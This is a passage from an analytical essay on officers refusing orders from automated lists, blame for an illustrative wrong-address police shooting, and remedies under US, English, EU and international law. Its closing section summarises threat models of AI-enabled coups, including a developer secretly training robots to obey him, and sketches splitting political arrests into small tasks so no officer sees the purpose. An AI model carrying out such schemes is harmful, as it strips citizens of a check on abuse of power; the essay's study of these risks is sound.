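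The designers of a list decide how much of the reasoning behind it officers can see. The Aksu spreadsheet gave a reason for every detention, and ELITE shows officers a dossier. A learned model's full calculation may be impossible to show, but an agency can still attach the records the model used. If the agency chooses not to, the officer can ask. If he avoids asking because he suspects the answer, he is in a weaker position than an officer who tried to find out. Courts in many countries treat this kind of deliberate ignorance as close to knowledge.

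#### When the officer knows the error rate

An officer who knows nothing about a person on the list may still know how accurate the list is. In the invented city scan, only 8% of the 10,890 flagged people were true targets. If a commander told his officers that figure and then ordered them to arrest everyone flagged, they would know without seeing a single file that the order lacked proper grounds for nearly all of those people.

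Most cases will be less clear, because police may lawfully arrest a person who turns out to be innocent, as long as they had reasonable grounds. A one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong person is far more serious than a one-in-ten chance of questioning him, so the same error rate could put an officer on notice in one operation and not in another.

The officer also has to know the software's error rate, and ICE has published none for ELITE. If an agency never tests its software, its officers don't know how often it is wrong, which helps excuse them. If courts accepted that excuse, agencies would have a reason not to test.

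The argument therefore holds for a fairly small group of soldiers, those who receive only a name or location, have no contact with the target before they use force, and have heard nothing about how often the list is wrong. The duty to refuse requires almost nothing of them, and any real check has to come from whoever adopted the list. The argument is much weaker for a constable who meets the person at the front door.

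#### When the facts are plain but the law is not

Soldiers may also fail to recognize that an order is illegal even when they know all the facts. The soldiers who closed streets for ICE in Los Angeles knew exactly what they were doing, but their superiors had told them it was lawful. Judge Breyer later held that it violated the Posse Comitatus Act. A private could hardly be expected to recognize a traffic cordon as manifestly illegal when federal judges needed months to decide whether it was illegal. Halevi's black flag test excludes illegality that only legal scholars can recognize, and better software would not make that kind of illegality easier for soldiers to see.

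### Whether people refuse in practice

A right to refuse has little effect if people rarely use it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In the best-known version, about two-thirds continued to the highest level. When the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth did. Some of the others told him they were raising the voltage when they were actually giving the weakest shock.

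That resembles what officials in Xinjiang did when they typed harmless answers into the app to close a case. It may suggest that people find it easier to disobey an authority who isn't there, in which case an instruction on a screen should be easier to resist than a sergeant's order. But Milgram's volunteers were civilians, and their instructions still came from a man, who could not see what they were doing. An officer whose phone reports his location and how many tasks he has completed has much less freedom to disobey unnoticed.

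The experiments on automation bias tested how people respond to advice, so they do not settle the matter. The West Point cadets could reject the AI's answer without disobeying anybody. A better test would give serving officers the same doubtful name as a recommendation, as a commander's order, and as an instruction from software that the commander has told them to follow. Researchers could then compare how many officers ask for a reason and how many refuse in each case.

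### The American dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds posted a 90-second video addressed to military and intelligence personnel. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, as telling them, "You can refuse illegal orders." The speakers did not name a specific order. At the time, critics were questioning the legality of American strikes on suspected drug boats, and states were fighting the National Guard deployments in court.

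President Trump accused the six of sedition and suggested they should be executed, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally censured Kelly and began proceedings that could have cut his retirement rank and pay. Hegseth could not do this to the other five, because only Kelly, as a military retiree, could be recalled to duty and disciplined under military law, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*

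Prosecutors tried to indict the lawmakers, but on 10 February a grand jury in Washington refused. Two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked the censure and the disciplinary proceedings. Leon reasoned that the military may restrict what serving members say, but that no federal court had ever applied those limits to retired members, according to Rizzo's *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*.

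Hegseth appealed. At the hearing on 7 May, two of the three judges seemed unconvinced by the government's argument. They pointed out that the military academies teach students that they can disobey illegal orders (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*). The third judge, Karen Henderson, appeared more sympathetic to the government.

The government's better argument, described in Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, was that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions showed he was really encouraging troops to disobey lawful orders. Judge Nina Pillard replied that he "never did say those words", as quoted in Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon’s Empty Case Against Mark Kelly*.

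The appeal was still undecided when the House of Representatives voted on 10 November 2026 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, effectively shelving them. One of the articles accused him of retaliating against Kelly, according to *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*.

So far the courts have ruled on a retired officer's freedom of speech, not on when a serving soldier must refuse an order. Nobody in the case seriously disputes the basic rule. Forty-one former military leaders and a veterans' group told the district court that Kelly had restated "a settled principle of military law". *Kelly v. Hegseth*, a summary by States United, which helped represent them, describes the video as a reminder that troops have an obligation to refuse, whereas Kelly said that they "can". The difference matters to a soldier given an order of doubtful legality, since he may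 be free to refuse it and still not be guilty if he obeys.

### Civilian control and equal treatment

Hegseth's reasons for censuring Kelly include a serious worry, whatever one thinks of the punishment. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon attempt to reduce Mark Kelly’s retired military rank* quotes his claim that Kelly had undermined the chain of command and "created confusion about duty". In a democracy, voters choose the government and the government directs the army. If soldiers obeyed only the orders they agreed with, they could overrule the government that voters had chosen. A general warning about illegal orders, with no examples, could also leave a nineteen-year-old soldier to work out the law of armed conflict for himself.

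Refusals can also be unfair. An officer may readily believe that the software has made a mistake about his neighbour, but much less readily about a stranger from a group he dislikes. Agencies buy such systems partly to prevent this favouritism.

The manifest unlawfulness test is narrow enough to ease part of the worry about civilian control. It gives a soldier no right to reject a deportation policy or a war because he thinks it foolish. As the table's middle row shows, he also has a strong reason to obey whenever he is unsure. The fear of widespread refusal would be more convincing if there were examples of it. In Los Angeles, where a court later found that troops had broken the law, no soldier is known even to have reported a violation of the rules on force.

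When officers work from automated lists, many of the refusals that matter dispute a fact, such as the suspect's identity, rather than the policy. An officer who says "this is not the man in the photograph" is helping the government to find the man it wants. A supervisor who asks for the reason in writing can usually tell him apart from an officer who says that nobody should be arrested for this offence. If the officer writes that the suspect has tattoos on both arms and the man at the door has none, somebody else can check that the same day. The record would also show whether he reports such discrepancies only for people from his own neighbourhood.

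## Who answers for the harm

If no officer refuses in time, a mistake in a list can lead to someone's death. In a hypothetical case, police are looking for an armed robbery suspect. A clerk updating his record from an old file enters the address of a flat the man left two years ago. A vendor's model that predicts where wanted people live scores the address 91 out of 100. A manager has told the warrants unit to carry out ten raids a week, and a supervisor approves that week's ten addresses in 15 minutes. At five in the morning, an officer breaks open the door. The new tenant, a nurse, comes into the dark hall holding a torch, and the officer mistakes it for a gun and shoots her dead.

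The vendor had warned in its manual that scores were unreliable for addresses more than a year old. The unit had also raided three wrong homes that spring, and the manager had read the incident reports.

| Person | What they knew | What they controlled | What they owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | The file was old | One entry in the database | To check the date of the address |
| Vendor | The model did badly on old addresses | How the model treated them, and what the manual promised | To test the model and warn the buyer |
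| Manager | Three recent raids had gone to the wrong homes | The weekly number and the time for checks | To find out why before ordering more raids |
| Supervisor | The score, but not the age of the address | Whether this raid went ahead | To look at the record behind the score |
| Officer | The robber might be armed, and someone in the hall was holding something | The shot | To fire only at a threat to life |

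All five contributed to the death. The clerk's mistake was small and common. The manager handled neither the record nor the gun, but he knew the most about how often the unit made mistakes, and he could have given the supervisor more than 90 seconds for each address.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with how people usually divide blame for the harm a machine causes. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual gives the user control by telling him what the machine will do, though for a candle this is common knowledge. Matthias argues that nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps changing its own rules as it learns.

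Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft without a pilot that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try. Together the two papers support this argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if he had control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that its makers and users could neither predict nor control.
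3. So neither the makers nor the users are responsible for the harm such an act causes.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible.

For the fourth step, Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people could take seriously. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear the blame. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

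The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a police manager may be able to predict how many addresses will be wrong even if he can't predict which ones. Suppose his unit raids 500 homes a year, 2% of them by mistake, and one in 100 of those mistaken raids ends in a death. He should expect ten wrong homes a year and a death about once a decade. The chance of at least one death in ten years is about 63%. If he has seen these figures, he can't call the nurse's death unforeseeable.

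Matthias rejects this kind of answer because a good average doesn't rule out a particular error. That is a fair reason not to blame the manager for choosing her door, but the manager did choose to run 500 raids at that error rate. Sparrow accepts similar reasoning for artillery, where the officer who orders the fire takes on the risk that some shells will miss. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails only once a weapon really makes its own choices, and an address model that ranks flats for a supervisor is far from doing that.

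#### When a person pulls the trigger

Sparrow says that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force avoids his dilemma, at least for a time. But he adds that a version of the dilemma remains if the person relies heavily on a machine for information. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar signals into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame for shooting.

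The officer in the hall is in a better position than the pilot because he can see the nurse. He mistook her torch for a gun himself, so the argument gives him no excuse for the shot. It may partly excuse his belief that an armed robber lived there, which came from the list and made him quicker to see a weapon. A court or an inquiry therefore has to judge both the decision to send him and the decision to fire, and different people may be responsible for each.

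The hypothetical case isn't a true responsibility gap, because the model did nothing surprising with the old address and several people failed to do things they could have done. It would come closer if the records had been up to date, the police had tested the model thoroughly, and the supervisor had spent a day on the address, but the model had still learned a false pattern that no test could have revealed. If the officer's mistake about the torch was also reasonable, then perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Such a death might still be an ordinary accident, like a brake failure that no inspection could have found. It feels different because the government chose to send armed men to her home, so her family can reasonably think that somebody owes them more than sympathy.

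### Many hands

The original case is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. This differs from a responsibility gap, where too few people are culpable. Many people are culpable in this case, but none of them did anything that seems as bad as killing a nurse.

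Thompson thinks investigators often stop looking for responsible individuals too soon. He suggests describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody was "the cause" of the death, but it is easy to find out who approved ten addresses without checking their dates. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. The manager can be responsible without having foreseen this clerk's mistake, because any competent manager knows that databases contain old addresses.

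The harm may be greater than everyone's fair shares of blame added together. Blaming the police force as a whole doesn't solve this, because it treats careful and careless officers alike and the force's members still bear the consequences. Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance to watch for defects in how the organisation works, and holding them to account if they don't. In this case, one official might have the duty to compare scores with what officers found at the door, and the power to stop the raids.

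Thompson admits that his solution, ironically, creates more hands. The official might also become a convenient person to blame, particularly if he can write reports but can't stop anything. And somebody still has to investigate in enough detail to tell the organisation what to fix. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 avoided blaming individuals because its leaders feared that a list of culprits would destroy the commission. Thompson objects that it reported agencies' failure to share information without identifying who should have shared it. An inquiry into the nurse's death would be just as unhelpful if it found only that "the address was not verified".

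### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled. In her account, blaming him protects the technology and the people behind it, just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off backup pumps, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level, and an indirect reading misled the operators. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

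Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. That outcome fits Elish's pattern, though the driver did have a duty to watch the road. Her concept works best as a warning to look further up the chain, and it doesn't show that the person at the end did nothing wrong.

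The officer who fired in the raid is the obvious person to blame, as the detectives were for Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. But unions, immunity rules and sympathetic juries often protect police officers, unlike plant operators. The clerk may be easier to blame, since a force that wants to keep its software could attribute the death to "a data entry error" and dismiss one badly paid employee. A fair test for either the officer or the clerk is whether a competent person with the same information, time and authority would have acted differently. The supervisor fails this test only if the system let him see the date of the address or he could have asked for it.

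### Three replies to the gap

Defenders of individual responsibility can begin with the decision to use the system. A police force that sends armed officers to addresses chosen by software it has never tested is culpable even if no one could have predicted the particular error. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the maker of a self-adjusting lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Sparrow thinks a buyer who knows a system's limits and uses it anyway takes on the responsibility.

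This reply covers the manager well, but recklessly buying bad software is a different wrong from killing someone, and the same risk may lead to a death under one manager and no harm under another. It also doesn't cover a force that tested its software properly and still killed the wrong person.

Others think that true responsibility gaps are rare or don't exist. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. Kiener (2024) goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and says that too many people are usually responsible for harm caused by AI. He uses "responsible" to mean having to answer to the victims, which he separates from blame. On his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything right.

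Kiener's main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver still owes the parents an account of what happened, and Kiener thinks this is because he caused the death and every driver has a duty to avoid hitting people. The officer who shot the nurse would also owe an account, even if his mistake was reasonable. So, most likely, would the supervisor and the manager. It is less clear whether the clerk would, because her duty to enter correct addresses may not have included a duty to guard against a shooting.

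Some philosophers deny that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgment. The deeper objection is that Kiener doesn't address Sparrow's demand for somebody who could deserve punishment, since an explanation from a blameless person doesn't meet it. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that this disagreement continues an old dispute about responsibility, over how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. Some deaths may leave a gap if responsibility means being a proper target of resentment, but few will if it means having to explain oneself to the victim's family.

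Institutions can also settle in advance who will answer for harm. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Volvo made a similar promise about accidents involving its self-driving cars, according to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book on AI in national security. For the raid, a chief constable or agency head could sign such a commitment before anyone uses the software.

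Sparrow objects that this punishes people for things they couldn't control. Their consent makes it fairer, at least if they were free to refuse the post. But their promise may be worth very little in practice. Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else responsible. If a court can enforce it, a promise to pay compensation is more useful to a family than a promise to feel responsible.

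### Suing American officers

If the officer works for an American federal agency such as the FBI or ICE, the nurse's family will struggle to sue him personally for violating her constitutional rights. No federal statute authorizes such a suit. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court nevertheless allowed a man to sue federal narcotics agents who had searched his home without a warrant. The Court allowed two more kinds of claim by 1980 and has refused every new kind since.

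In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border claimed that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground on his own property. The Supreme Court held that judges should not create a claim if there is any reason to think Congress might be better placed to do so. It also treated the Border Patrol's complaints procedure as an adequate alternative, although the innkeeper had no right to take part in it. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), the Court rejected the claim of a prisoner who said guards had beaten him, and no justice noted a dissent.

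The nurse's family could argue that armed agents in a home are exactly what *Bivens* was about. The government would reply that this is a new kind of case because it involves a different agency, a warrant or a list produced by software. A court might dismiss the case over any one of those differences.

Some states have tried to create a right to sue under state law. In December 2025 Illinois passed a law that lets people sue over constitutional violations during civil immigration enforcement, and the federal government challenged it in court. The Illinois law would not help in this case, because the officers were looking for an armed robber.

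A city police officer is easier to sue, because a federal statute, Section 1983, allows claims against state and local officials who violate constitutional rights. But the officer has qualified immunity unless earlier cases made it clear that the conduct was unlawful. In *Jimerson v. Lewis* (2024), a federal appeals court granted immunity to a Texas police commander whose team had raided the wrong house. He had made some effort to find the right one, and the judges found no earlier case that clearly established that his conduct was unlawful.

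Whether the shooting was justified is a separate question. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider everything that led up to a police shooting, not just the moment when the officer felt threatened. That helps the family use the wrong address and the dark hall as evidence. The Court did not decide whether an officer loses his justification if he created the danger himself, and the officer in the raid could argue that the people who planned it created the danger.

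People further up the chain are harder to hold liable under Section 1983. The supervisor and the manager are liable only for their own violations, not their subordinates'. The city has no qualified immunity, but the family must show that a city policy or settled practice caused the violation. A quota might count as city policy if the manager had the authority to set policy for the city. The family would still have to connect the quota to this shooting, perhaps by showing that the manager ignored the three wrong raids in the spring.

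### Claims against the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States itself for some wrongs its employees commit. A family must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years. If the agency refuses to pay, the family can sue, but a judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages.

*Martin v. United States* (2025) arose from an FBI raid on the wrong house. In October 2017, agents broke into a family's home near Atlanta before dawn, set off a flash-bang grenade and pointed guns at the adults while their seven-year-old son was in the house. The intended house was nearby. The lead agent had relied on his own GPS device, which he later threw away, so nobody could check what had gone wrong.

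Lower courts had dismissed the family's claims. The Supreme Court unanimously revived the case but did not decide whether the government had to pay. It sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider whether the exception for "discretionary functions" applies, which protects choices that involve policy judgment. Congress had amended the Act in 1974, after wrong-house raids in Illinois, to allow claims for certain intentional wrongs by law enforcement officers. The Court held that this amendment does not override the discretionary-function exception.

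That exception would affect the five people in the hypothetical case differently. The decision to buy the software and the manager's weekly target both look like policy, but the clerk's typing error involves none. The family might therefore be able to claim for the typing error, the smallest mistake in the chain, but not for the decision that made such mistakes likely to kill. The Act doesn't cover the negligence of independent contractors either, so the family would need another way to sue the vendor.

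English law makes it easier to sue. A chief constable is liable for wrongs that officers commit on duty, so a family can sue him without showing that he was personally at fault. In January 1998 a Sussex officer shot dead James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed, during a dawn raid on his flat. The raid was based on badly flawed intelligence. A judge directed the officer's acquittal on a murder charge, and a case against three officers involved in planning the raid collapsed.

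In the civil case, *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the House of Lords let the family pursue a claim for battery although the force had already admitted negligence. An officer on trial for murder needs only an honest belief that he was in danger, but in a civil case the belief must also be reasonable, and the police have to prove it. The nurse's family could therefore win damages even though a jury had acquitted the officer.

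The organisation can also face criminal charges. In July 2005 London police shot Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, on an Underground train after mistaking him for a suspected suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged no individual officer. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under health and safety law of failing to protect the public, but added that the officer in command bore no personal blame. The judge fined the force £175,000. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the decision not to prosecute individuals had not violated the right to life.

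Such a conviction suits cases where many people contributed to the harm, because prosecutors don't have to find one person whose fault was large enough. But the fine came out of public money. Thompson's objection to purely collective blame also applies, since a force can pay the fine and keep the same people in the same jobs.

### The vendor

The nurse's family might sue the vendor for negligence or for selling a defective product, even though they never signed a contract with it. They would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused her death. The vendor would say that the clerk supplied the old address, that the manual warned about old addresses, and that a police officer made his own decision to shoot. If the warning was clear, it is also evidence against the city, which used the scores anyway.

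American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. That was an early ruling, and the police case has an extra difficulty because people acted between the model's output and the death.

A vendor to the federal government may have a further defence. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier of military equipment can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts disagree on how far the defence extends beyond the military. The defence would be weak if an agency bought a standard product and never examined its design.

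Contractors sometimes lose in court. In November 2024 a federal jury in Virginia ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators to the American army, to pay $42 million to three Iraqis for its part in their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. The lawsuit began in 2008. Unlike CACI's employees, who worked in the prison, a software vendor's engineers may never learn which homes the police raid.

A new European Union directive on product liability makes such claims easier. It expressly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced if someone else also contributed to the harm. The family would still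 have to persuade the court that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and that the wrong address helped cause the shooting.

Santoro proposes settling some of this when the government buys the system. Vendors would have to show how their systems respect set limits before they could win a contract. In the case of the raid, the contract could bar the model from scoring an address more than a year old. If the model did so anyway, the city would have a simple claim against the vendor. The family might have one too, if the contract gave victims the right to enforce it.

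### Commanders and states

Prosecutors, not families, bring cases based on command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, they must prove that a military superior had effective control over the people who committed a crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew about the crime or consciously ignored information that clearly pointed to it. The commander of a paramilitary police unit could fall under the stricter military rule if he effectively acted as a military commander.

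The nurse's death would almost certainly not qualify, because one mistaken police shooting is not an international crime unless it forms part of a war or a widespread attack on civilians. Even in a war, an honest mistake of fact could clear the soldier who shot her, and if he committed no crime, his superior can't be liable for failing to prevent one. If honest soldiers regularly form false beliefs because of a list, their commander could therefore escape this charge too. Prosecutors might instead charge him with his own part in the attacks if he kept using a list he knew included civilians.

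In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe, among other things, that both men were responsible as civilian superiors for attacks directed at civilians in Gaza. Israel rejects the allegations and the court's jurisdiction. The court has no police force and relies on governments to make arrests. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte over killings in his campaign against drugs, for which officials had drawn up lists of suspects. The prosecutors accused him of taking part in a common plan to kill, rather than of failing to control his subordinates.

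Under international law, a state is responsible for what its police, soldiers and other organs do, even when they exceed their orders, so a court can hold it responsible without identifying the guilty individual. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 and killed 298 people. The judges thought that whoever fired it had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They did not need to establish exactly who fired it, because Russia was responsible both for its own forces and for the separatists it supported.

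That ruling would have solved the problem of many hands, but Russia left the Convention system in 2022 and refuses to carry out the Court's judgments. Most other legal routes also depend on a state's consent. People usually can't sue a foreign government in their own country's courts for what its army did abroad. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not admit legal responsibility.

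### Secrecy and missing records

All these routes require evidence, and the government or its vendor usually has it. The Miller Center excerpt describes a "double unaccountability" in national security. Outsiders often can't learn which agency acted, and even if they do, they may not be able to tell which of the people who built, trained and used an AI system caused the error. Contractors make this harder because the American freedom of information law does not apply to them.

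American courts can exclude evidence or dismiss a case if the government shows that a trial would reveal state secrets. At the end of 2003, Macedonian border officers detained Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whose name resembled a suspected terrorist's. They handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan for about four months before releasing him. An American appeals court dismissed his lawsuit in 2007 without deciding whether his account was true, because the case would have exposed state secrets.

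El-Masri's claim failed in the United States, which had imprisoned him, but in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account and ordered Macedonia, which had handed him over, to pay him €60,000. Once he had given enough evidence, the Court expected the Macedonian government to explain what had happened, and the government could not do so convincingly.

The nurse's family would need the record as it stood on the morning of the raid, including the date on the address, the version of the model that scored it, and how long the supervisor had the file open. If the vendor updates its model every month and keeps no copies, an expert may be unable to reproduce the score of 91 by the time the case reaches court, though the clerk's entry, with her name and the time, will probably still be there.

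## What changes if machines replace the officers

All the automated decisions described so far needed a person to carry them out. A border guard had to turn the Russian traveller back, and an official in Xinjiang had to go to the villager's house. Most of these people complied, but a government that relies on people has to allow for refusals. Some researchers argue that the possibility of refusal has always limited what rulers can do, and that automation could remove that limit.

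### The argument from refusal

The argument has five steps:

1. A ruler who wants to repress a population needs many people to do it.
2. Some of those people will refuse, and the ruler has to allow for that.
3. Automation reduces the number of people the ruler needs.
4. Machines obey whoever controls them.
5. So automation removes a check on the ruler's power.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar use this reasoning to explain how one person might seize a country. They write that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Robots that replaced soldiers would have no such loyalty unless somebody built it in. A head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces, so he could give a respectable reason for wanting the robots to obey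 him. In one of their scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots during a crisis. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first.

The ruler would need to automate only part of the army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Someone other than the ruler could also control the machines. A developer could secretly train them to obey him, or a hacker could take over many at once through a shared flaw.

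*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting. It describes two ways human security forces restrain a government. First, a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its police and soldiers come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Second, they can refuse particular orders, collectively or individually.

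Governments would automate for ordinary reasons, such as keeping up with rival states, saving money, and preventing bribery. Crime might fall, but the restraint that human officers provide would weaken, and better surveillance could let the state stop protests before they grew.

The two accounts imply different remedies. A rule about who may command the robots could stop a plotter but would do little about a government that slowly stopped needing its citizens' cooperation.

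Automation can make a plan more likely to be carried out by reducing the number of people who could stop it. Suppose a plan to arrest the members of a parliament needs 20 commanders, any of whom could wreck it by refusing, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is 12%. If automation cuts the number of commanders to three, that chance rises to 73%, even though each is as likely to refuse as before. Real commanders watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all. A ruler can also replace a commander who refuses.

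The full argument depends on machines that don't exist yet. Forethought's coup scenarios require AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and most of the scenarios with robot armies assume robots that can do all of a soldier's work. Cost may not be an obstacle for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once the robots are mass-produced.

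### How often refusal has mattered

Forethought calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Historical evidence gives this claim some support, but not enough to call the check crucial.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. They argue that this is partly because soldiers and police find it easier to change sides when the people in front of them are unarmed. By their count, security forces shifted their loyalty in roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns.

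The other half won without such a shift, for instance because business leaders or foreign allies abandoned the government. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since soldiers may desert a government because they can see it is about to fall, in which case their desertion is partly a result of the campaign's success. On the other hand, the figures leave out crackdowns that rulers never ordered because they doubted their troops would obey. If refusal works mainly by deterring rulers, counting campaigns will understate its importance.

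Leipzig in 1989 seems to be a case of deterrence. On 9 October, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through the East German city against the Communist government. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and members of the paramilitary factory militias, though some militiamen had refused to turn out. Local Party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The acting Party leader in the district telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and let the march go ahead.

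No clear order to shoot came in Leipzig, so few people refused one. Officials had other reasons to hesitate, including the size of the crowd and the knowledge that Soviet troops would probably stay in their barracks. But a commander who isn't sure his men will obey has one more reason to wait for instructions.

Refusal had failed in Beijing four months earlier. General Xu Qinxian would not lead the 38th Group Army into the city against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The government removed him, and his army went in under other officers. A court-martial later sent him to prison. Residents had blocked the first troops in May, so the leadership brought in units from across the country. On the night of 3 June and the next morning, the troops shot their way to the square, killing hundreds of people and perhaps thousands.

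The general who refused was about as senior as anyone who could have, yet the Chinese leaders only had to find someone else to carry out the order. The leaders were also united by then, while the officials in Leipzig could not get a decision from Berlin.

In January 2026 Iran's security forces, including the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia, crushed protests across the country. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more. Any individual refusals could have gone unrecorded because the authorities had cut off the internet, but they were too few to stop the killing.

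Governments have long had ways to make refusal less likely without machines. They recruit from a loyal minority, pay elite units well, or send troops to places where they have no relatives. These methods can work for years and then fail. Syria's army kept Bashar al-Assad in power through 13 years of war, then fell apart in less than two weeks in late 2024 as rebels advanced. Many of its soldiers took off their uniforms and went home, which robots would not do.

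Human soldiers can also seize power themselves. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other elites took power by force or the threat of it. A president with an automated army would have less to fear from his generals. In some countries that might protect an elected government, but it would also make the generals less of a threat to a president who cancelled the next election.

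Some people will refuse orders, but they have seldom stopped a determined and united government. The argument for human officers can rest on this weaker claim, because a check that works only occasionally may still be worth keeping if it works when a government is about to fire on a crowd.

### When people remain but know less

A government could weaken refusal as a check on its power long before it has robots. Software can choose the targets, split the work into small tasks and record who completes them, while people still make the arrests. Armies already divide some work this way. The American military's Maven system, for example, helps find targets that people then approve and attack.

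Suppose a president wants 300 opposition organisers in custody before an election. If he sends the whole list to a police chief, the chief and everyone he shows it to will recognise that the targets are political opponents. Suppose he instead uses a dispatch system that sends one task each to 300 teams in different cities. Each team sees only a name, an address and an allegation of tax fraud. Other officers receive instructions to close a street or drive a van. If a team declines, the system offers the task to another team within a minute and alerts a supervisor.

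No officer here has received an order that looks plainly illegal, so none would have a legal duty to refuse. They may not feel uneasy either, since arresting one man for tax fraud is ordinary police work. Only the president, a few aides and whoever entered the list know the purpose. An officer who becomes suspicious also has to consider that the software is monitoring him, as officials in Xinjiang had to.

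Bureaucracies have always hidden the purpose of tasks from the people who perform them. Software makes this faster and requires fewer middle managers, who are often best placed to notice a pattern. In the 2025 Los Angeles deployment, soldiers could seal off a site without learning how ICE had chosen it.

The method has limits. Officers talk to each other, and 300 arrests would be in the news by morning, though the organisers would already be in cells. It would work less well against a famous politician, whom the officers would recognise at the door, but most of the people detained in Xinjiang were not famous.

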